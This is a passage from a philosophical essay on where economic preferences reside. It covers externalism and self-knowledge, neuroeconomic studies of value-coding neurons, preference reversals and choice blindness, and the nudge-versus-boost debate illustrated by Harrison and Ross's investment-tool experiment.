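Narrow content seems more useful for predicting what people will do than for judging whether they got what they wanted. An observer who knew only the patient's notional world could predict that he would ask for treatment, but not whether any doctor could provide it. The bride with the fake ring would behave the same way if it were gold. To judge whether people are better off by their own preferences, economists need to know what those preferences are about in the real world.

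Someone who thinks all content is narrow must reject externalism. But they could still hold that facts about preferences depend on interpretation, because an observer has to work out which world would suit the person.

### Knowing what one wants

Externalism seems to threaten people's knowledge of their own preferences. In 1750 Oscar couldn't have told H<sub>2</sub>O from XYZ, so it may seem that he didn't know which he wanted. The philosopher Andrew Woodfield accepted that another person might be better placed than the thinker to know which object a thought was about. This would be awkward for anyone who relies on asking people what they want, as doctors and economists often do.

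Burge later replied that whatever makes Oscar's want a want for H<sub>2</sub>O also makes his thought "I want water" a thought about wanting H<sub>2</sub>O, so he can't get it wrong by confusing the two liquids. Davidson argued that a speaker's regular use of words helps to give them their meaning, so the speaker, unlike a listener, can't generally be mistaken about what those words mean. Leclerc rejects Davidson's view that mental states are brain states but calls this answer a breakthrough.

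A person can also know what they want without being able to tell it apart from every possible substitute. A woman can know that her husband is in the kitchen even if she couldn't tell him from an identical twin, as long as no twin is likely to be there.

The philosopher Paul Boghossian raised a more difficult case. Suppose someone secretly moves Oscar to Twin Earth and leaves him there long enough for his word "water" to refer to XYZ. If Oscar then learns that such moves happen, he can't tell from memory which liquid he wanted ten years ago. Boghossian argued that since Oscar hasn't forgotten anything, he can't have known at the time either. But people can lose knowledge without forgetting; for example, you may know which coat on the rack is yours until somebody hangs up an identical one.

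These replies don't help the woman with the probability curve. They guarantee at most that she is right about preferences she can describe in her own terms, such as a preference for being insured, and she has never thought about her preferences in terms of curves. But externalism isn't the reason she doesn't know the curve, since she doesn't know the curve for her pupils either.

She might disagree with the economist and say she isn't a pessimist. According to Ross, such a self-description also gives other people a standard to hold her to. She will have made it true if she starts turning down overpriced insurance, but if she keeps buying it, the economist may know this preference better than she does.

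## Whether preferences can be found in the brain

Even if the content of a preference depends on the outside world, the preference could be a state of the brain. Fodor thought that beliefs and desires were brain states. More recently, neuroscientists have recorded brain cells whose activity varies with how much an animal values its options. Both Fodor's view and these recordings challenge Ross's claim that preferences are not inside people.

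### Sentences in the head

According to Fodor's language of thought theory, a homeowner who wants a low deductible has a sentence in her brain that means that she has a low deductible. The sentence is in an inner code called Mentalese, and some part of her brain carries it as ink carries a printed sentence. It is a desire because it makes her try to get a low deductible, but the same sentence would be a belief if her brain used it as a description of how things are. Klempner (1997), in *A Defense of Intentional Realism*, explains that on this theory a scientist with a good enough scanner could point to part of a man's brain and truthfully say that it was his belief that snow is white.

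One of Fodor's reasons was that anyone who can think one thought can also think related ones. Anyone who can believe that John loves Mary can also believe that Mary loves John, which is easy to explain if thoughts have parts that we can rearrange like words. His other reason was that wants seem to cause actions, and he said it would be "the end of the world" if they did not literally do so. The homeowner signed the form because she wanted the cover, and a state of her brain is the right sort of thing to move her hand.

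Klempner agrees that wants cause actions but thinks the theory is false. On Klempner's view, which is close to Dennett's, wanting something is a complicated disposition to behave in certain ways. Klempner also thinks we could have families of thoughts without sentences in our heads.

Fodor's theory is also incomplete when applied to preferences. If the homeowner had one sentence for a low premium and another for a low deductible, we couldn't tell from those sentences alone which she would give up to get the other. Her brain would also need some way of registering how much she wants each thing, and many neuroeconomists, who study how brains make economic choices, think they have found one.

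### Cells that follow the value of juice

Neuroeconomists usually hold that the brain gives each option a value and then compares the values. On their account, it values food, money, safety and everything else on a single scale, which they call a common currency.

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, tested this account on monkeys choosing between two juices in varying amounts. A monkey usually liked one juice better but would take the other if there was enough of it. In one example, its choices implied that a drop of juice A was worth 4.1 drops of juice B. The researchers recorded 931 cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the brain just above the eyes, and examined their activity in seven periods of each trial.

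They found cells that followed the value of one of the juices on offer, and others that followed the value of whatever the monkey chose. A third group followed which juice it chose. The table applies the example to two invented offers, with values in drops of juice B.

| Type of cell | One drop of A or six of B (monkey takes B) | Two drops of A or six of B (monkey takes A) |
|---|---|---|
| Offer value, juice A | 4.1 | 8.2 |
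| Offer value, juice B | 6 | 6 |
| Chosen value | 6 | 8.2 |
| Chosen juice | B | A |

A cell that follows chosen value should respond about equally when the monkey takes one drop of A and when it takes four drops of B, although the two differ in taste and amount.

*The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex* (Padoa-Schioppa and Assad, 2007) reported that these responses did not depend on which other juice was available. An animal that gives each juice a fixed value can't have circular preferences like the stamp collector's.

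These recordings showed only that the cells' activity was correlated with the monkeys' choices. In 2020 researchers in Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory passed small electric currents through the same region while two monkeys were choosing. The stronger currents made their choices more erratic. Weaker currents, applied while both juices were on offer, shifted their choices in a predictable direction.

The prediction relied on these cells adjusting to the range of amounts on offer. A small increase in activity represents more juice when the amounts range from zero to ten drops than when the maximum is two. The current should therefore add more value to the juice with the wider range, and the monkeys did shift towards that juice. WashU Medicine, Padoa-Schioppa's medical school, traced the underlying theory to Daniel Bernoulli, Adam Smith and Jeremy Bentham in the eighteenth century when it announced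 the result. A later paper, *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, found that weak stimulation could also disrupt the comparison of the two offers without changing the value of either.

Experiments on rats have been less favourable. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* found that rats chose as before when researchers shut down the inner part of the orbitofrontal cortex. In another experiment, which separated choosing from learning, value signals in the orbitofrontal cortex seemed to affect the rats' choices only indirectly, by supplying information to a learning process elsewhere in the brain.

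### Whether a value signal is a preference

Suppose the monkey experiments are right and these cells cause choices. The cells that follow chosen value still couldn't be the monkey's preference for juice A, because they respond to the value of the chosen juice whichever juice it is, and so respond in the same way to enough of juice B. The cells that follow the value of a particular juice are better candidates. Together they could carry the information that a drop of A is worth about four drops of B, which is very nearly the content of the preference the researchers attributed to the monkey.

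This seems to be a real difficulty for Harrison and Ross, at least for simple rewards. They say that preferences *generally* have no distinct neural realisations, so they could allow an exception for thirsty monkeys. But they would then need to explain why human preferences between drinks are different from the monkeys'.

They have a better answer in the case of the homeowner. A strong value signal for the low deductible would be consistent with either a dislike of uncertainty or a wish never to borrow from her brother. The signal might cause her to sign the form, but what she preferred would depend on much else about her, and perhaps on her surroundings.

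The researchers also had to attribute a preference to the monkey before they could find its value cells. They worked out from its choices that A was worth 4.1 times as much to it as B, much as economists estimate attitudes to risk from lottery choices, and then looked for cells whose activity matched. The cells are no less real for this, but if a cell's activity stopped matching the monkey's choices, we would probably conclude that the cell's activity had reflected something other than value, not that the monkey was wrong about which juice it preferred.

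### The case against values in the brain

We can measure value only through preferences, so we have no independent standard for checking whether a cell encodes value. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, call this the neuroeconomic relativity problem. By "value" they mean a single number for how much an option is worth, on a scale that covers every kind of good. They accept that people can work out such numbers when they need to, but doubt that the brain normally does.

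Many choices don't require calculating a value for each option. Someone deciding between an orange and a car will take the orange if she is very thirsty and the car if she has to get somewhere, without calculating what either is worth. Someone looking for a flat can compare the rents, then the sizes, then the neighbourhoods, and take whichever flat is best on most of them. In experiments that let people decide which information to look at, they tend to compare all the options on one feature before going on to the next, which would be an odd way to calculate a total for each option.

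Hayden and Niv also think that neuroscientists have been too quick to interpret brain activity as representing value. A valuable option attracts attention, excites the animal and makes it move faster, so cells that track any of these would appear to track value. In a 1999 experiment by Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz, cells responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Those responses look more like the result of a comparison than a value used to make one. Most cells in the region show no relation to value, and some become less active as value rises.

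They proposed a stricter test. If cells use a common scale, two symbols that each signal 0.1 millilitres of juice should together produce the same response as a different symbol that signals 0.2 millilitres. As far as they knew, nobody had tried this.

Their alternative is that animals often learn what to do without learning what anything is worth. Suppose four levers give one, two, three and three drops of juice. An animal that repeats whatever turns out better than expected may end up always pressing the third lever. Its tendencies to press the four levers would then be 0, 0, 1 and 0, and nobody could tell from these numbers that the fourth lever was as good as the third, or that the second was better than the first.

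An experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues fits this alternative. People learned which of two options won more often, and which of two others lost less often. They then chose between the worse option from the winning pair and the better option from the losing pair. Many chose the option from the losing pair, which would be expected if they had learned to pick one option in each pair and avoid the other, but not if they had learned what each option was worth.

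If Hayden and Niv are right, nothing in the brain normally corresponds to an economist's utility function. They cite Milton Friedman's comparison of economic agents to a billiards player who makes excellent shots without knowing the geometry. This fits Harrison and Ross's view, since they don't claim that anyone performs their calculations. But the lack of a utility function in the brain wouldn't show that preferences are outside the head. An animal's tendency to press a particular lever is a state of its nervous system, and a functionalist could call that state a preference.

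### Replies and newer recordings

Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, replies to Hayden and Niv that the brain uses a common scale of value while it is learning, even if it no longer needs the scale when it chooses. On this view, to learn that the third lever is best, the animal must register how much each press brings in. If some levers give juice and others safety, it must also weigh juice against safety.

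Sripada makes a similar point about shortcuts such as comparing flats by rent alone. People use different shortcuts for different problems, and they usually pick sensible ones. Sripada cites experiments suggesting that they learn which to use by tracking how well each has worked and how long it took. Sripada concedes that a person using a shortcut doesn't choose directly by the value of the options, but argues that value explains why she used that shortcut.

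The two sides are closer than they appear. Hayden and Niv had already accepted that this sort of learning requires some common scale for rewards, though they doubted that the scale would be as consistent as economists' utilities. Sripada agrees that values in the brain needn't obey the economists' axioms. The reply is also weaker support for inner preferences than for value in the brain. If the homeowner's brain weighed costs and benefits years ago, when she got into the habit of buying plenty of cover, it may contain no value for the low deductible today.

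In *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, Perkins and Rich (2025) looked more closely at how monkeys compare options. Each of two drinks appeared on a screen as a pair of bars, one for its sweetness and one for the chance of getting it. Two monkeys chose between the drinks more than a thousand times in a typical session. The researchers tracked the monkeys' eyes and recorded 322 cells in total.

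At any moment, only about 10 per cent of the cells had activity that varied with both the sweetness and the probability of the chosen drink, as it should in cells that represent the drink's overall value. Between 20 and 30 per cent had activity that varied with just one. When a monkey looked at one drink's sweetness bar, cells tended to respond more strongly the sweeter that drink was and less strongly the sweeter the other was. The first drink's probability did not affect their response. The monkeys also moved their eyes between the two sweetness bars, or the two probability bars, more often than between the bars of a single drink.

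These results support Hayden and Niv's view that an animal can choose without calculating an overall value for each option. Some common scale is still needed, though, because the monkeys gave up some sweetness for a better chance of getting the drink. Something in their brains must have weighed the difference in sweetness against the difference in probability.

Other recent results give the neuroeconomists more support. Grabenhorst, Schultz and Ferrari-Toniolo (2026), in *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom*, tested this axiom of expected utility theory on two macaques. Under the axiom, if an animal prefers a large drink to a medium one and a medium one to a small one, it should like some gamble between the large and the small as much as the medium. The researchers identified such gambles from the monkeys' choices. Cells in the amygdala, a structure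 deeper in the brain, responded equally to options that a monkey liked the same amount. They did so even in a task that involved no choice, which makes the response harder to explain as the result of a comparison.

Livi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, addressed a different worry, that researchers find distinct cell types because they assume each cell tracks only one variable. They reanalysed recordings from mice without this assumption and found that the arrangement of the proposed decision circuit did not depend on it.

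According to *Subjective Values in Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, a systematic review from August 2026, it is still unresolved whether choices always require an overall value. There is good evidence that monkeys' brains register something like value for drinks, but much weaker evidence that people consult such values whenever they choose.

### Mentalism without a place in the brain

Mentalism about preferences can be true even if neuroeconomists never find preferences in the brain. Dietrich and List accept that the physical facts, including those about a person's brain, determine all the facts about her mind, but they deny that the best explanation of her behaviour must therefore be about her brain.

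In one example, a cat appears in the kitchen while its owner is preparing food. To explain this, one could try to trace the signals from the cat's nose through its brain to its legs, or say that it wants to eat and believes there is food in the kitchen. If the owner moves the food to the living room and lets the cat smell it, the second explanation needs only a change in where the cat believes the food is, while the signals would have to be traced all over again.

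Putnam and Fodor argued in the 1970s that the same belief or desire can correspond to an enormous variety of brain states, so a science of brain states would miss what people who share a desire have in common. Fodor could hold this view while also thinking that desires were sentences in the brain, because two books can contain the same sentence in different inks and alphabets. A scientist might be able to point to one man's desire for tea in his brain without finding the same kind of brain state in a neighbour who also wants tea.

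Even if neuroscientists never find a brain state that all tea-lovers share, mentalism could still be true, so Harrison and Ross can't use that failure as an argument against Dietrich and List. The two pairs disagree about whether a preference must be a real state of the person at all.

Dietrich and List allow that evidence about the brain could sometimes help us choose between explanations. They discuss the economist Amartya Sen's example of a dinner guest who takes the medium apple when there is a large one and the small apple when there isn't. No ranking of apples by size fits both choices. The guest may be following a rule of politeness, or have a more complicated preference about how each apple compares with the rest. Dietrich and List expect the guest's own account, or behaviour in other situations, to help decide between these explanations. Evidence from the brain might help too, but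 it has no special authority.

### Preferences that depend on the question

Experiments on behaviour raise a problem for both sides, because people's answers can depend on how someone asks. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic studied choices between pairs of bets like these:

- A safe bet, with 35 chances in 36 of winning $4 and one of losing $1.
- A long shot, with 11 chances in 36 of winning $16 and 25 of losing $1.50.

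The two bets are worth almost the same on average, about $3.86 and $3.85. Many people choose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot when valuing each bet separately. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, 127 of 173 participants did this with every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to show that the effect would disappear under proper economic conditions, including real money, but it didn't.

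If people's brains stored a value for each bet, pricing the bets and choosing between them should reveal the same ranking. Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people instead construct their preferences when they need them. Someone naming a price may start from the $16 prize and not reduce it enough for the poor odds, whereas someone choosing pays more attention to the chance of winning. Hayden and Niv use this work as evidence against a single value scale in the brain.

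But preference reversals cause trouble for attribution too. An observer who wants the ranking that makes the best sense of a woman's conduct has two rankings and no obvious way to decide which is the mistake. Dennett's test for real patterns offers some help. Because the reversals are regular, the short description "she gives too much weight to the prize when she names a price" captures a pattern that predicts a good deal of her behaviour, though it doesn't settle which bet she prefers.

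The quantitative intentional stance has the same difficulty in practice. If Harrison and Ng had asked people to price lotteries instead of choosing between them, they might have found people fonder of long shots and reached different conclusions about who should have bought insurance.

### Defending a choice one didn't make

An obvious response is to ask people why they chose as they did. In 2005 the psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall, with two colleagues, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. After some choices, the experimenter handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked them to explain their choice. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the other photograph instead.

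Participants noticed the switch as it happened only about 13 per cent of the time. The detection rate rises to about a quarter if it includes those who said afterwards that they had suspected something. In the remaining cases, they explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected, and some mentioned details that only the rejected face had. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, although the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any. The researchers called this choice blindness.

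The effect extends beyond photographs to tastes and smells. In 2010 the same group asked 180 supermarket shoppers to taste pairs of jams and smell pairs of teas, then secretly switched the samples. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches. Even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they noticed no more than half the time.

These people may still have preferred one face and then forgotten which, since they had little reason to care about either. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with photographs in 2013 and found that participants detected 33 per cent of the switches. When an interviewer first helped them recall in detail how they had made their choice, they detected 80 per cent. Apparently, people could recall more about their choices than they did when simply asked for their reasons.

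Still, the participants who praised the wrong face can't have got their reasons from a stored preference for it. They seem to have assumed, as an observer taking the intentional stance would, that they had chosen the face in front of them, and then worked out what someone might like about it. This fits Ross's view that we interpret ourselves much as we interpret each other. It also means that what people say about their preferences is weaker evidence than would be ideal for Ross's method.

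Johansson and Hall's group later found that participants who had accepted a switched photograph and explained why they preferred it were more likely to choose that face when they saw the pair again. If the same thing happens with insurance, an adviser who asks a client to explain why she prefers low deductibles may be helping to create that preference.

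## Changing the person or changing the person's surroundings

An employer who wants her staff to save more can enrol them in a pension automatically, or she can teach them to work out what they will need. Most people would say the first method changes the workers' surroundings and the second changes the workers. But if preferences aren't inside people, it is less clear how anyone could change a person's surroundings without changing her preferences. Harrison and Ross ran into this problem when an investment company hired them to test a tool for its customers.

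### A pension default and a medical test

A nudge changes the setting of a choice in a way that alters what people choose without requiring them to think differently. It leaves every option open and hardly affects what the options cost. The standard example is a default, which is what people get if they do nothing. *Nudge Versus Boost* (Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig, 2015) describes two pension plans that enrolled employees automatically. One plan set the default contribution at 3 per cent, and 28 per cent of employees paid that rate. The other set it at 6 per cent, and 49 per cent paid that rate.

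A boost teaches or equips people to decide better for themselves. Suppose that 0.3 per cent of people have a certain cancer, and that a test detects half of these cases but also gives a positive result to 0.3 per cent of everyone else. Most of us would struggle to say how likely someone with a positive result is to have the cancer. The problem is easier in natural frequencies, which are counts of cases. Out of 10,000 people, 30 have the cancer, and 15 of them test positive. About 30 of the other 9,970 also test positive. So 15 of the 45 people with positive results have the cancer, or one in three. Medical students solve such problems far more often when they see counts instead of probabilities.

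A leaflet that gives probabilities as counts helps a patient understand that leaflet. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) call this a short-term boost. In a long-term boost, the patient learns to turn any probability into counts, so she can do it at the next hospital or at the bank.

### Why boosts seem more respectful

Paternalism means interfering with people's choices for their own good. Harrison and Ross report that many economists accept it when it only corrects failures of rationality, but want a moral justification for anything that goes further. On this view, an employer may help workers reach the retirement they already want, but needs a moral justification for deciding what sort of retirement they should have.

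Critics say nudges are manipulative even when they serve people's own ends. A default affects workers who never get round to changing it, and some may not realise that it affected them. Defenders reply that every enrolment form needs a rule for workers who don't respond, so the employer might as well choose a helpful one.

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff argue that boosts respect people's autonomy more than nudges do. A boost works only if the person cooperates, so its purpose has to be clear to her and she can refuse it. Once she has the skill, she can use it for goals her teacher never thought of, or to see through a misleading advertisement. An employer who sets a default has to decide in advance how much workers should save, although some may have good reasons to spend the money on their children's education instead. If the employer chooses badly, workers who haven't noticed the default can't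 complain about it.

Nudges also require more trust in whoever designs them. *Nudge versus boost* (2020) models policymakers whose goals may differ from those of the people they nudge. These policymakers could permanently remove the bias that makes the nudge work, at no cost, but those who want to keep nudging have a reason to leave it in place. In *Moving from nudging to boosting*, Hertwig, Michie and colleagues (2025) argue for a general shift towards boosts, citing the COVID-19 pandemic as a reminder of how much depends on people changing their behaviour.

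Harrison and Ross point out that the moral case for boosts relies on a boundary between a person's inner and outer environment. An employer who sets a default changes something outside the worker, whereas a teacher improves something that belongs to the worker. If we can't say which side of the boundary a change falls on, we can't use the boundary to decide which changes need a moral defence.

### A tool for investors

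In 2014, a large South African seller of investment funds hired Harrison and Ross. Many of its customers bought funds that suited their savings goals, provided they could hold them through occasional falls in value. When the funds fell, these customers sold or switched, which made their losses worse. The company had mixed incentives, because it earned commission from frequent switching, but disappointed customers sometimes withdrew all their money.

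The company had a prototype interactive tool that let people explore each fund's past ups and downs in a form the company thought they would find easy to grasp. The tool also identified the type of fund the company considered right for someone with the user's background, finances and goals. Harrison and Ross don't describe it in more detail, to protect the company's intellectual property.

They tested it on 193 employees of the University of Cape Town. Each employee made 50 choices between pairs of lotteries. The economists used these choices to estimate attitudes to risk, much as Harrison and Ng had done for insurance. Each employee also had 65 rand, then about $6, to invest in any mix of eight simulated funds modelled on real ones. Everyone saw each fund's expected returns, variability and largest past fall. A randomly chosen group used the tool before investing. Participants received whatever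 their investments earned in a simulated market.

For each person, the economists worked out which portfolio was best given that person's attitude to risk. They measured the welfare loss as the certainty equivalent of this portfolio minus that of the one the person chose, and could calculate it for 174 of the 193 people. The best portfolio always consisted entirely of the two funds that invested mainly in shares. Most participants put more than half of their money into these funds but kept some in safer ones, which left them worse off by the standard of their own lottery choices.

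Attitudes to risk can't be estimated exactly, so Harrison and Ross repeated the comparison in 500 simulations, each with slightly different estimates. On average, the mean welfare loss was R57.28 lower in the group that had used the tool. It was lower in every simulation, and the difference was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level in 392 of them. The result therefore doesn't depend on one set of estimates, but it might not recur with other people, because every simulation used the same participants and investments. The gain is surprisingly large for an investment of R65. A few participants had estimated losses of more than R300, and such extreme estimates may have inflated the average.

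The tool helped people whose choices fitted expected utility, but it helped people whose choices fitted rank-dependent utility much more, partly because the second group had lost more without it. Harrison and Ross sorted people into these groups with the kind of test that Monroe criticised. They told the company that the tool's value would depend on how many of its customers belonged to the second group, which they couldn't learn from the university employees.

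### Four points each

Harrison and Ross then asked whether they had been helping the company nudge its customers or boost them. They used eight questions from Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig about what each approach has to assume. The tool matched a nudge on four and a boost on four.

| Question | Nudge | Boost | Investment tool | Tool matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must people be able to notice their error? | No | Yes | No | Nudge |
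| Must they be able to stop or override it? | No | Yes | Yes | Boost |
| Must the designer know people's particular goals? | Yes | No | Yes | Nudge |
| Must the designer know how those goals vary across the group? | Yes | No | Yes | Nudge |
| Must experts be less prone to error than the people choosing? | Yes | No | Yes | Nudge |
| Must the designer be benevolent? | Yes | No | No | Boost |
| Must people be able to acquire the skill? | No | Yes | Yes | Boost |
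| Must people be motivated to use it? | No | Yes | Yes | Boost |

On the first question, most of the company's customers never thought that selling early had been a mistake, though some were disappointed in the company or their adviser. The tool could help them without their realising it. But they had to be able to choose differently after seeing the information, so the tool matches a boost on the second question.

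Harrison and Ross thought the answers about goals were obvious, because they had urged the company to find out more about its customers' attitudes to risk. They also thought that experts had to be less prone to error than the customers, and doubted that explaining the difference between the two models of risk to investors would generally help. They didn't think the company had to be benevolent, since it had a commercial interest in customers holding on to their funds. The last two answers follow because the tool does nothing for someone who can't follow the information or won't look at it.

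Some of these answers could easily have been different. The company needed to know its customers' attitudes to risk to predict how much good the tool would do, but the tool could inform an investor whether or not the company knew hers. If we change the two answers about goals, the tool matches a boost on six questions and a nudge on two. On the other hand, a company that earns commission from switching benefits from its customers' patience only up to a point. An investor who relies on its recommendation may need it to be benevolent after all, in which case another answer would match a nudge. The exact tie therefore matters less than the fact that the tool both gave people information they could use as they liked and recommended a type of fund.

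### What externalism adds

Harrison and Ross think the tool is hard to classify partly because of externalism. They argue that if the exact preferences economists attribute to an investor aren't in her head, the line between treating the person and treating her surroundings blurs.

Yet none of the eight questions is about where a preference is. Suppose externalism is false and each investor's attitude to risk is a fact about her nervous system, like the way her pupils respond to light. She still couldn't state it, experts would still know more about it than she did, and all eight answers would stay the same. Now suppose externalism is true but investors know their own attitudes to risk. The company could show each of them which funds fitted her attitude and let her check the reasoning, which would look much more like a boost.

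People's ignorance of their own risk preferences seems to be the main reason the tool involves nudging. Harrison and Ross come close to saying this when they trace the nudging side of the tool to a gap between what people understand about complicated decisions and what they reveal in simple lottery choices. An investor who can't see how her choice of funds conflicts with her choice of lotteries has to rely on someone else to tell her, wherever her preferences are located.

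We can also say where the cause of a change lies without saying where the preference lies. Dennett's drinks machine came to prefer different coins when someone shipped it to Panama. An engineer could instead have left it in the United States and adjusted it to take dimes. Its preference would have changed either way, but we can easily tell that only the adjustment would have altered the machine itself. Similarly, while the tool is on an investor's screen, the screen is part of the reason she chooses well. If she still chooses well a year later on another company's website, the reason probably includes a lasting change in her.

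Ross could reply that skills are attributions too. When we say that someone understands risk, we describe a pattern in what she does, and perhaps no distinct state of her brain is the understanding. That may be true, but to tell whether a lesson changed her or merely supported her while it lasted, we need to know only whether the pattern persists when she moves from one setting to another.

Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig also reply that boosts were never meant to be limited to changes within the person. They include changes to a person's surroundings among the possible boosts, and in their 2017 paper they deny that boosting is "introversive". One of their examples is a course that taught owners of small businesses to keep business money in one drawer and household money in another, and to leave an IOU whenever they moved money from one to the other. At the end of the month, they could count the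 business drawer to find their profit. An owner relies heavily on the drawers to keep the money separate, but if she understands why she has them, she could use two purses equally well.

On this reply, a boost differs from a nudge in how it works, not in where it happens. Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig cite a study that described the benefit of a cancer test in one of two ways. Of the people told that testing would cut their chance of dying from the cancer by about a third, 80 per cent said they would probably have the test, compared with 53 per cent of those told that it would cut the chance from around 3 in 1,000 to around 2 in 1,000. Both statements were true and both were part of people's surroundings, but only the second told them how much they stood to gain. That difference seems to be the one that matters morally, and it doesn't require a boundary between inner and outer environments.

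It can still be hard to tell how a change works. Some researchers think defaults succeed because people are slow to act, and others think people take the default as a recommendation. Two workers might stay with the same pension default, one because she never opened the letter and the other because she assumed her employer had taken good advice.

Harrison and Ross think it implausibly strong to claim that nudges and boosts are indistinguishable, and they accept that the difference matters when people worry about paternalism. *A reply to Luc Bovens* also treats the contrast as one of emphasis, in what to target, how far people's minds can change and which values to favour. Harrison and Ross reject only the rule that every nudge needs a moral defence and no boost does. Their own case supports them, because a company that earns commission on the funds it recommends has something to justify even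 if its customers learn from the experience.

### Preferences before and after

Attributing preferences causes more trouble when a change affects the preferences we would use to judge it. Harrison and Ross describe preferences as relationships between a person, her surroundings and whoever interprets her. They imagine that Carol, who goes to work for the pay, wins a lottery and no longer needs the money. An observer who knew this would stop saying that she preferred the pay to a day off, although nobody had taught her anything. An economist can deal with this case by describing her preferences in more detail, since she may always have preferred leisure if she could afford it.

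The pessimistic woman with the $2.40 insurance policy is a harder case. Suppose someone teaches her to think of the risk as 10 people in 100, and she then weights the odds accurately and stops buying the policy. Each time she declines it, the lesson costs her 42 cents by her old preferences and saves her 45 cents by her new ones.

Perhaps the lesson only cleared up a misunderstanding. If her pessimism had been a considered attitude, we might expect her to keep buying. Because she stopped, we have some evidence that her pessimism was a mistake about how to achieve her ends. The evidence isn't conclusive, because counts may also make a loss feel more remote.

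Other cases involve no misunderstanding. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff suggest that a savings boost could strengthen people's sense of connection with their future selves. In an experiment they cite, people who interacted with computer-aged images of themselves were more likely to choose later rewards over immediate ones. They presumably already knew that they would grow old. If someone saves more after such an exercise, her earlier preferences may imply that she now saves too much, and her later ones that she used to save too little.

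### Judging by the person's own standards

Harrison and Ross estimated people's attitudes to risk before assigning some of them to use the tool, then judged their investments by those estimates. Under this method, a company can't change what customers want and then take credit for satisfying them. But the method also counts some successful learning as harm. If a man who used to hate exercise came to love running, he would be judged worse off for running because his old preferences would be the standard.

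We could judge by the later preferences instead. Harrison and Ross mention that few smokers regret having quit, while most who continue regret their lapses. But a persuasive enough salesman could pass this test whatever he sold. People who defended a photograph they hadn't chosen were later more likely to choose it, so a change may itself cause some of the approval people later give it.

The smokers are a convincing example because many of them also wanted to give up beforehand. That suggests counting a change as an improvement only if the earlier and later preferences both favour it. This rule is safe, but it doesn't settle the case of the woman who stopped buying insurance, since her earlier and later preferences conflict.

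A follower of Dennett might look for the attribution that makes the best sense of the woman's whole life, before and after the lesson. But if the lesson changed her permanently, there may be one good pattern for each period and none that covers both. An observer who pooled all her choices would tend to favour the longer period, so the verdict would depend largely on when she had the lesson, which seems a poor basis for it. If she had the lesson at 30, she would turn out to have been mistaken in her twenties, whereas if she had it at 70, she would be mistaken from then on.

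It would be better to ask her in advance whether she wants a lesson that may change how she deals with risk. Ross can take her answer into account, like anything else she says about herself. She can't know exactly how the lesson will affect her, and her answer may depend on how the question is worded. But if she consents, her teacher has a reason to go ahead that comes from her, and nobody has to decide which of her attitudes to risk is the true one.

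### Judging by other standards

A government that sets a pension default for millions of people can't ask each of them first. It could judge the default by what the philosopher John Rawls called primary goods, things people can use whatever else they want, such as income and liberty. More income in old age is useful to almost everyone, including people whose tastes change. This standard works better for groups than for individuals, because it doesn't determine how much a particular worker should give up now for a larger pension, or whether peace of mind is worth an overpriced insurance policy.

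A standard based on money alone would be simpler, but Harrison and Ross deny that they want policymakers to treat everyone as if they preferred the highest average return. Still, they are less willing to accept people's existing attitudes to risk for investments than for insurance. They also say that the tool made pessimists act more like people who maximise expected utility. If pessimism is part of what those investors want, this sounds more like changing their ends than helping them reach those ends.

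In this study, the choice of standard probably made little difference to the advice. Every best portfolio used only the two share funds, and anyone with little or no aversion to risk should have put everything into one of them. So an investor who moved money out of the safer funds would usually have done better, judged both by her estimated preferences and by average returns. If the funds had suited cautious and bold investors differently, the economists would have had to choose between the two standards.

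One could also judge a change only by how it came about. By this standard, a lesson is acceptable if it is open about its purpose, gives true information and leaves the person free to refuse. This covers much of what people value in boosts, but an honest and open teacher can still give bad advice. The standard seems most useful as a condition on any intervention, alongside another standard for whether people end up better off.

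### Whether the effect lasts

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff propose a practical test to separate nudges from boosts, which is to remove the intervention and keep everything else the same. If people return to their earlier behaviour, it was probably a nudge, and if the new behaviour persists, it was probably a boost. They add that a nudge may turn into a boost if people form a lasting habit, as diners might after years in a canteen that puts the fruit first.

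If a behaviour persists after the surroundings change, that doesn't by itself show that the person has changed. A worker whose employer enrolled her in a retirement plan at 6 per cent may still contribute 6 per cent years after the employer abolished the default, because she has never looked at the form. We would learn more by watching how she saves in a new job with no default, or how she handles a mortgage, because a skill should carry over to some new tasks and the effect of a default should not.

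In a 2001 study of this kind, Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer used a computer program to teach some people to turn probabilities into natural frequencies, and taught others to put the probabilities into the standard formula. They found no decline in the frequency group's performance after 15 weeks. According to Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig, both kinds of training carried over equally well to new problems, but people who learned to use frequencies improved more at first and retained more of what they had learned.

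This is good evidence that a short course can change what people are able to do without help. It doesn't compare a boost with a nudge, since both groups received training. The problems also had correct answers, so the researchers didn't have to ask whose preferences the training served.

Harrison and Ross measured the effect of the investment tool only on choices people made just after using it. A follow-up could bring the participants back months later, offer them unfamiliar funds without the tool and have them repeat the lottery choices. If those who had used the tool no longer chose better than the rest, it had probably helped them only while they had it. If they still chose better and their lottery choices hadn't changed, they had probably learned to act on the attitudes to risk they already had. If their lottery choices had changed too, the tool might have altered those attitudes, and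 the economists would have to decide whether to judge the new investments by the old lottery choices or the new ones.
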